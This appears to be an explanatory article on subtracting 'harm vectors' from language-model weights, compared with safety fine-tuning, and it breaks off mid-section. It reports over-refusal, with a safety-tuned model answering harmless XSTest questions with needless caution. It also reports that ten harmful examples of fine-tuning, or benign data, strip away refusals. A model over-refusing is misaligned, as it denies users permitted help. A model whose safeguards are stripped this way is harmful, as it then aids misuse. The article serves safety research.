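# Subtracting harmful behaviour from language models with task arithmetic, compared with safety fine-tuning

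## Harmful outputs, refusals and safety fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word using probabilities it computes from the words so far. Models learn to do this from very large collections of human writing, and along with grammar and facts they pick up insults, slurs and instructions for committing crimes. Developers usually respond with safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples or preferences that teach it to avoid harmful answers. Task arithmetic is a newer alternative. Researchers train a copy of the model to behave badly, work out how that training changed it, and subtract the change from the model they want to use.

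### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, most of which multiply them by large tables of weights, called matrices. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights store what the model has learned, so two copies of the same program with different weights can behave quite differently. The letter θ commonly stands for all of a model's weights.

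Fine-tuning takes a model that already works and continues its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to make the example answers a little more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises the following sum over the training examples:

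Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning adds a number to each of the original weights θ, so the fine-tuned model has weights θ + Δθ. Training sets these numbers, and nothing in the formula limits their effect to the task being trained.

A change to every weight takes as much storage as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut this cost by forcing the change into a compact form. Their method leaves an original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

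W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. GPT-3 uses matrices with 12,288 rows and columns, each holding about 151 million numbers; at r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. Adapting only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at that rank shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A low-rank change cannot express every possible adjustment, but Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. They also point out that subtracting BA from the adapted weights recovers W₀.

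### Three forms of safety fine-tuning

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that hired workers had written to provoke a model into bad answers, rephrased them as instructions, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned on the combined set. One pair consists of a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house and a reply with an apology, a mention of the law and an offer to help with something legal.

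Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's judgments of the model's own answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

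Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same objective by training the language model on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

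Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round change the weights most. To use DPO for safety, a developer makes the refusal the preferred answer and the harmful reply the rejected one.

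All three methods act on which answers are probable. None of them contains a term that asks the model to lose what it knows.

### Toxic text, refusals and knowledge

"Less harmful" can mean that a model writes less toxic text, declines harmful requests, or lacks the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Papers often treat these as the same thing, but a model can do well on one and badly on the others.

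When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm in the real world. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A polite response can also contain harmful content, such as a recipe for a poison.

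A model can also refuse a harmful request while knowing how to fulfil it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. On a separate test of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, the share of answers with the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and the other categories, so it must already have had most of the knowledge. Removing such knowledge may not always be desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a common misconception, which a model ought to be aware of without asserting it. But if the aim is to make a model *unable* to help, a high refusal rate is not evidence of success. Testing for that requires getting past the refusals, for instance by giving the model an exam on the dangerous subject or trying to train the behaviour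 back in.

### Measures and their errors

For toxic text, researchers typically give the model the beginnings of sentences and run its continuations through a toxicity classifier, a smaller model that scores text for insults, threats and hate. These classifiers are fast and need little compute, but they are poor at detecting answers that help users do harm. Qi and colleagues tested three of them on 100 harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21, Perspective 17 and Detoxify 27. GPT-4, using a written policy, gave all 100 answers the worst rating.

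For refusals the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for N test prompts x₁ to x_N, each trying to bring out a harmful behaviour y:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

The judge c, nearly always another language model, returns 1 if the model's answer f(x_i) carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The word "attack" comes from work on tricking models, but researchers also report the rate for requests that contain no trick, sometimes under names such as harmfulness rate or harmful compliance.

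The result of that formula depends heavily on the judge, c. Mazeika and colleagues found that many earlier judges failed on simple but unusual cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a harmful passage on an unrelated subject. With judges that only search for stock phrases, the length of the answer alone could shift the rate by up to 30%. Newer judges still disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. People had counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks, while the evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators all agreed on 928 answers, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that people had counted as successful attacks. The scoring cutoff mattered as much as the choice of judge. On one five-point scale, counting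 scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues count only the top score, so their rates may well be low.

Model judges more often mistake safe answers for harmful ones than the reverse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with human judgements of 6,442 answers and found that they substantially overstated the success of attacks. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, a human check of 500 answers found 43 safe answers that the judge had flagged and 3 unsafe ones that it had missed. The judge tended to respond to the topic of an answer and overlook its content. But in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the *HarmBench* classifier more often erred in the other direction, missing 21 successes and wrongly counting 6 failures as successes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria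 and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that accuracy also varies by subject, with judges handling violence fairly well and bad financial advice poorly. No single correction will fix all these errors, so attack success rates from different papers can't be safely compared. Differences between models under the same judge deserve more trust, especially when they are large.

It is also easy to get a low attack success rate by ruining the model, because a model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish scores zero.

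A model that refuses every request would avoid harmful outputs but be useless, so over-refusal tests count how often a model declines harmless requests. The best known, XSTest, uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where one can shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 of these questions, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half with needless caution.

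Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a jump after an edit is a sign of damage, such as a model that now produces gibberish. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 10 matches the average uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity does not show that a model can still reason or do sums, so researchers also test utility with reading questions (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions from many fields (MMLU). Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on several such tests drop after RLHF and called the loss an "alignment tax".

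Utility tests can miss both excessive refusals and lost safety. The model that Bianchi and colleagues trained scored 77.16 on BoolQ with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000, although by then it refused harmless questions. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on partly harmful data. As the harmful share of the data increased from 10% to 30%, the share of harmful responses rose from 35.2% to 40.9%, but the main helpfulness score hardly changed, falling from 0.508 to 0.504.

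### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

With all the harmful examples removed, the same Llama-2 model still gave harmful responses 32.0% of the time. Qi and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo part of a model's safety training, even when the people doing it have no bad intentions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over popular collections of instructions and answers: Alpaca, Dolly and, for Llama-2 only, LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. The table gives the share of harmful instructions whose responses got the worst rating before and after this fine-tuning.

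| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested that the damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse, but they did not test either explanation.

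The effect also appears in more recent models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Two judges from different model families agreed on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA-trained models. No human checked the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain rises this large. Chance also affects the results, since repeating a run with a different random seed changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points.

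How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends a good deal on the kind of data. Among the seven models in the main LoRA experiment, each trained three times per dataset, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken them, which fits what Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found in *Do as I Do (Safely)* for data with clear right answers. But the mathematics set GSM8K raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage from GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept refusing after training on that data. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict.

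Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, on each original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the signal at the request held up less well, at 84%. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Even so, fine-tuning seems to have weakened the step from recognising a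 harmful request to refusing it, rather than the recognition itself.

This is a practical problem for developers, because almost everyone who adapts a model fine-tunes it. Adding safety examples to the training data helps only in part. When Qi and colleagues mixed them into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. Repeating the full safety training after every customisation would be very expensive. But if the damage lies in a change to the weights, it may be possible to repair it by subtracting a harmful change from the finished model, without training that model again.

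## How a harmful behaviour is subtracted, and the first test on toxic text

To get a harmful change to subtract, researchers first make a harmful model on purpose. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. They define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from, taken number by number. A harm vector is the task vector of a model fine-tuned on harmful text or harmful answers. Making one and subtracting it takes five steps:

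1. Collect examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic comments or harmful answers to requests.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples in the ordinary way, so that it shows more of the behaviour. The original has weights θ_start, and the copy ends up with weights θ_harm.
3. Take the difference, τ = θ_harm − θ_start. This is the harm vector.
4. Choose the scaling coefficient, λ, which sets how much of the vector to subtract. Researchers try several values and compare the resulting models on held-out data, meaning text that played no part in the fine-tuning.
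5. Subtract: θ_new = θ − λτ.

The θ in the last step is the model one wants to use. Often it is θ_start itself, but it can be another model, such as one that a developer has since fine-tuned for customer service. It must have the same architecture as θ_start, because every number in τ needs a matching weight. In the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, all the models in a calculation also came from the same pre-trained model.

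Only the second step involves training. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Trying a new λ takes one more subtraction and another round of tests, which requires far less computation than training again. But *NegMerge* (2024) reports that the results of subtraction depend heavily on the fine-tuning settings, and that each new harmful copy needs its own search for λ.

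### A model with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights. Fine-tuning on toxic text raises the first by 0.10, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.30. The last column of the table shows the edited model at λ = 0.5.

| Weight | θ_start | θ_harm | τ | θ_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.95 |

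Each weight moves half as far as it did in fine-tuning, in the opposite direction. The third weight becomes 0.80 − 0.5 × (−0.30) = 0.95.

Suppose the model scores an insult as a possible next word by multiplying its weights by 2, 1 and −1 and adding the results. The insult scores 0 in the original model, 0.5 in the harmful copy and −0.25 in the edited model, so the edited model is less likely than the original to produce it.

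With θ = θ_start, the formula for the edited model becomes

θ_new = (1 + λ)θ_start − λθ_harm

On a straight line through the models, the original is at 0, the harmful copy at 1 and the edited model at −0.5. An average of the first two would fall between them, whereas the edited model falls outside that range, which is why Ilharco and colleagues describe subtraction as extrapolation. No training run produced the weights at that point. In the toy model, reversing the change in the weights exactly reverses the change in the score, because the score is a plain sum. A real language model has many layers that do more than add and multiply by constants, so only testing can show whether its behaviour also reverses.

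### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. The harmful data came from Jigsaw's *Civil Comments*, a collection of about two million comments on news sites. Each comment's toxicity score is the fraction of the crowd workers rating it who called it toxic, and the team used only comments with scores above 0.8. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, 32,464 comments passed this filter.

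The team trained a copy of GPT-2 Large on the toxic comments for five passes and subtracted the harm vector from the original. Each model then generated 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial", an opening meant to make toxic text more likely. The team scored the continuations with Detoxify, one of the toxicity classifiers described earlier. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

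They tried eleven values of λ, from 0 to 1, and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. This selection rule ensured that any rise in perplexity would be small, so the experiment measured how much toxicity they could remove within that limit.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
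| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Harm vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtraction cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The toxic share fell less in the smaller models of the family, from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The drop in GPT-2 Small could be due to chance. Ilharco and colleagues concluded that the method works better on larger models, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

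### The random vector and gradient ascent

Ilharco and colleagues used the random vector to test whether any change of the same size would have worked. For each layer, they drew random numbers and scaled them to match the overall magnitude of that layer in the harm vector. Neither toxicity nor perplexity changed, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

This control is fairly weak, because a random change to hundreds of millions of weights is unlikely to correspond to any particular behaviour. A stricter control would subtract the task vector of a copy trained on *harmless* comments from the same sites. Subtracting any vector learned from online comments might push a model away from the style of online arguments and reduce toxicity as a side effect, and the experiment did not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues print two continuations from their edited model, one about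 an arts festival with activities for children and the other about story structure, whereas one from the original GPT-2 is a rebuke to somebody for misusing a forum. A few samples can't show which explanation is right, but these fit a change of style as well as they fit the removal of toxicity.

Gradient ascent, a technique from earlier work on unlearning, trains the model to raise its error on the toxic comments instead of lowering it. It eliminated toxic continuations but pushed GPT-2's perplexity above ten billion. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so even guessing completely at random would give a perplexity of only about 50,000. Yet gradient ascent would have ranked first if the methods were judged only on their share of toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score was 0.45 even though none of its continuations counted as toxic, probably because Detoxify gives middling scores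 to gibberish.

The comparison is not quite fair to gradient ascent. The team could adjust λ until subtracting the harm vector did little damage, but they applied gradient ascent at full strength. In a separate test on image classifiers, they tried models partway between the original and the gradient-ascent version, and these gave a better trade-off than subtraction. They report no such test on GPT-2, so the table shows that full-strength gradient ascent ruins a language model, but not how a weaker version would have compared.

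### Subtraction against training on harmless text

Of the methods in the table, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments (those with toxicity scores below 0.2) is the closest to safety fine-tuning. The resulting model did worse than the edited one on both toxicity and perplexity, but only 18 of its 1,000 continuations (1.8%) were toxic, compared with 8 (0.8%) for the edited model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for judging such a gap. For a share p measured on n samples, the standard error is

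SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and for the difference between two models A and B it is

SE_difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The standard error is about 0.28 percentage points for the edited model and 0.42 for the model trained on harmless comments, which makes 0.51 for the difference. The gap of 1.0 point is about two standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 2 points. The formula is only approximate with so few toxic texts, and a simple count gives slightly weaker evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally toxic, each of the 26 toxic texts would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would still occur about once in 13 tries. The evidence for the drop from 4.8% to 0.8% is much stronger, at more than five standard errors.

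These calculations cover only random variation in sampling from finished models. Retraining the harmful copy can also change the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues reran the experiment with the same prompt, classifier and rule for choosing λ, subtraction reduced the toxic share from 5.8% to 2.0%, which is no better than the 1.8% that Ilharco and colleagues got by training on harmless comments. Ilharco and colleagues also capped the perplexity of the edited model but report no cap for the model trained on harmless comments, so a gentler training run might have closed part of the gap in perplexity. Subtraction clearly made GPT-2 less toxic, but it is much less certain that it worked better than ordinary training on harmless text.

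### Gaps in the measurements

The classifier and the harm vector share a data source. Two of Detoxify's three main versions were trained on Civil Comments. Hanu, in *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, warns that Detoxify is likely to flag any comment containing swear words or insults, whatever the author's tone or intent. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from a drop in swearing. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already questioned whether lowering automatic scores that are already very low makes text any less toxic to human readers. That doubt applies to an average score as low as 0.01.

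Ilharco and colleagues repeated the test with another classifier, Perspective, and with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for measuring toxicity. They used about 1,200 especially difficult openings and a random sample of 1,000 others. Subtraction again reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large with little change in perplexity, so the effect does not depend on one prompt or one classifier. But they saw considerable room for improvement on the difficult openings.

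Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is also unlikely to reveal whether a model has become worse at handling African-American English or text that mentions minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic with the same comments, including fine-tuning on non-toxic ones. Perplexity rose most on harmless tweets in African-American English and on tweets that mention minority identities. With one technique, it roughly doubled on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, the study's comparison dialect, and more than quadrupled on those mentioning minorities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the data, because annotators often mistake African-American English for toxicity and many toxic comments attack minorities. They did not test subtraction, but a harm vector made from the same comments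 could easily carry the same associations.

Tests of ability can reveal further damage. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) test plain subtraction as a baseline on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than any GPT-2. It reduced the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3, but on ToxiGen, a test of subtler hate speech, only from 79.1 to 73.1. The average score on four tests of ability fell from 35.9 to 31.5. The score for school mathematics did not fall, but the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks dropped from 39.0 to 30.1. Damirchi and colleagues were promoting their own refinement of the method, so they had little reason to make the baseline perform as well as possible. Still, their results suggest that the favourable trade-off in GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models.

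GPT-2 is not a chat model and has no safety training, so the experiment could not show whether subtraction strengthens or weakens refusals. It also could not test jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safety training. The team did not ask the edited model for help with crimes, or fine-tune it again to see whether the toxicity would return. These are the main safety questions about today's chat models. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it showed that subtracting one set of weights from another could reduce an unwanted behaviour in a language model without wrecking the model.

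### Image classifiers

The same paper gives clearer results for image classifiers, partly because accuracy is easier to measure than toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with written descriptions, and tried to remove eight abilities one at a time, including reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. They chose the largest λ that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors lowered the targeted accuracy only to 60.9%.

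Results varied between tasks. Subtraction cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4% to 2.7%, but on a set of scenes such as churches and towers it cut accuracy only from 68.3% to 50.8%. It worked best where fine-tuning had raised accuracy the most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning brings little gain, the vector has no clear direction to reverse. They regard this as a limitation of the method, because a behaviour that a model already shows strongly is harder to remove. GPT-2 was a favourable case, since fine-tuning raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%.

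### Subtraction with LoRA

LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as the product BA, which complicates subtraction. It might seem that one can reverse the change by flipping the sign of every stored number, but the two minus signs cancel:

(−B)(−A) = BA

The result is the harmful model again. To reverse the change, one must flip the sign of B or of A and leave the other alone:

(−B)A = −BA

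If B and A were the single numbers 2 and 3, their product would give a change of +6. Flipping both signs would still give +6, while flipping only B's sign would give −6. The edited matrix should be W₀ − λBA, so the scaling coefficient λ must also multiply only one of the two. Multiplying both by 0.5 would subtract a quarter of the change instead of half.

Zhang and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-2 Large and compared them with subtraction after full fine-tuning.

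| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| LoRA copy trained on toxic comments | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Signs of A and B both reversed | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Only the sign of B reversed, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| Subtraction after full fine-tuning, λ = 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |

Reversing both signs left the model exactly as toxic as the toxic copy, as expected, because the two changes cancel out. Reversing only B left one toxic continuation in 1,000, and perplexity rose less than with full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LoRA did better because it modifies far fewer parameters and so disrupts less of the model. The comparison does not confirm this, because the LoRA copy also trained for twice as many passes and with a learning rate 50 times as high.

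Other compact forms of fine-tuning need their own rules for subtraction. Zhang and colleagues also used (IA)³, which learns multipliers for some of the model's internal numbers. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, so the opposite of 1.2 is 0.8. Reversing the multipliers this way lowered the toxic share to 0.9%. Flipping their signs instead, so that 1.2 became −1.2, pushed perplexity above 800.

Zhang and colleagues next tested Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA that follows instructions. They had ChatGPT write an instruction to match each of thousands of toxic comments, and trained Alpaca-LoRA further on the resulting 26,792 pairs. They then subtracted the change at λ = 0.4. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic replies fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, it was zero before and after. GPT-4 rated the edited model's replies to the ordinary instructions slightly less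 helpful, at 7.63 out of 10 compared with 7.87 for the original. Three of the researchers also compared the two models' replies. On ordinary instructions, they preferred the edited model 27% of the time and the original 31%, and rated the rest as ties.

This model was closer to a modern chatbot than GPT-2 is, but the test still measured rudeness. An instruction counted as toxic if Detoxify scored it above just 0.01, and one of the printed examples is a request to describe people with foolish opinions. In another example, the models were told to insult someone on the internet. The original model wrote an insult, while the edited one apologised and declined. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, because the instruction data had contained nothing similar. They did not count how often it happened.

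## Why subtraction can remove one behaviour and leave others

Subtraction changes every weight that the harmful fine-tuning changed, yet GPT-2 lost little of its ability to predict Wikipedia articles. The simplest explanation treats the model's output as if it changed in a straight line. Let f(x; θ) be the output for an input x, for example the score that a model with weights θ gives to an insult as the next word. For a small change τ in the weights,

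f(x; θ_start + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_start) + τ · ∇f(x)

The gradient, ∇f(x), lists how fast the output rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying each weight's change by its rate and adding up the results. Replacing τ with −λτ gives

f(x; θ_start − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_start) − λ τ · ∇f(x)

Subtracting λτ from the weights changes the output f(x) by approximately −λ τ · ∇f(x). The gradient differs between inputs, so the same weight change can affect some outputs much more than others. If τ · ∇f(x) is 0.5 for a prompt that invites insults and 0.01 for a question about baking, subtraction at λ = 0.5 lowers the first output by about 0.25 and the second by about 0.005.

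The approximation fails when the change is large enough for the gradient to change along the way. The next term in the expansion grows with λ² and keeps its sign when τ is reversed. Suppose adding τ has a linear effect of +0.5 and this next term adds +0.2. Subtracting τ at λ = 1 then changes the output by −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, while doubling λ changes it by only −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. Another error arises when the model being edited is not θ_start, because its gradients may differ from those that shaped the harm vector.

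Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove that after one step of plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the training error times the learning rate. Subtracting that vector is therefore the same as taking one step of gradient ascent. Longer training makes this match approximate, with a discrepancy that depends on curvature, although on image tasks the gradients from the first five passes through the data still pointed in much the same direction as the first. The result is also not exact for Adam, the type of optimiser most developers use. Still, it suggests why gradient ascent wrecked GPT-2 while subtraction did not. Repeated ascent steps can keep raising the error without limit, whereas subtraction moves the weights in one fixed direction by a distance set by λ.

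### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the straight-line approximation explains task arithmetic. They replaced each of the CLIP image-text models described above with its straight-line approximation and applied the same task vectors. In one of the smaller models, adding eight task vectors together gave an average accuracy of 57.1% with the approximation and 71.4% with the real model, so task arithmetic must also use the curved part of the model. But subtraction worked better in the approximation, where it cut average accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 14.8%, compared with 24.0% in the real model, with almost the same loss of accuracy in general object recognition.

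They concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement: separate directions in the weights change the output on separate sets of inputs. For task vectors τ₁ to τ_T with coefficients α₁ to α_T, it requires that

f(x; θ_start + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_start + α_tτ_t) if x belongs to task t

f(x; θ_start + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_start) if x belongs to none of the tasks

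With a single harm vector and α = −λ, the second line means that the edit leaves the output on every harmless input unchanged. The definition doesn't require the harmful behaviour to disappear, so a model could meet it perfectly and still respond to harmful requests after the edit. Successful subtraction must also reverse the vector's effect on harmful inputs.

No real model meets the definition exactly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP falls short by counting, for pairs of tasks, how often adding each task's vector changed the model's predictions on the other task's images. Such changes were rare near the starting weights and became common once the coefficients exceeded 1, which helps explain why the best λ is usually small. Larger models had larger regions with few changes. This gives some support to Ilharco and colleagues' suggestion that subtraction works better in larger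 models.

The separation between tasks comes from pre-training. The same small model, fine-tuned from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors together produced a model that scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model.

These are not chat models, and the tasks are unusually easy to keep apart because no picture of a handwritten digit is also a picture of a car. The team did find a region of low interference in T5, a small language model, but only for one pair of tasks, rating film reviews and answering questions. Harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot can be nearly identical. Someone who asks which cleaning products produce a toxic gas may want to avoid the gas or to make it, so no division of inputs into harmful and harmless sets can place that question correctly.

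### Making a vector that interferes less

Disentanglement can come from the pre-trained model or from how researchers build the task vector, as *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to improve the vector through linearized fine-tuning, which trains the straight-line approximation itself. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction then reduced accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet, the general test, was 72.5% in both cases. However, a linearized model takes two to three times as long to run and about twice as much memory to train.

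Linearity alone does not keep a task vector from affecting the wrong inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, state the missing condition for a linearized model. For every input x from another task,

τ · ∇f(x) = 0

Checking this directly would require data from all the other tasks. Their method, TaLoS, instead trains only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive, as measured by the average squared gradient. This works because the same weights tend to be unimportant for many tasks. When the team used data from one task to identify and remove the tenth of the weights with the least effect on the output, the models kept their accuracy on the other tasks. TaLoS freezes 90% to 99% of the weights, and many small changes to the rest are enough to learn the task.

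The table gives average accuracy on the unwanted tasks after subtraction, so lower is better. In every case the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task.

| How the team made the task vector | Largest CLIP model | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.6% | 41.5% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 10.9% | 41.4% |
| TaLoS | 10.7% | 37.2% |

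TaLoS produces about as much forgetting as linearized fine-tuning in CLIP and somewhat more in T5, and each training step on T5-Large takes half as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. But the results differ much more between the CLIP and T5 columns than between the methods. Iurada and colleagues conclude that removing one language task without harming others is inherently harder than removing an image task. The strong results with CLIP may therefore not carry over to language models.

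### A proof for a very simple transformer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove that subtraction can forget one task and keep another under certain conditions. Their edited model is

θ_new = θ_start + τ₁ − λτ₂

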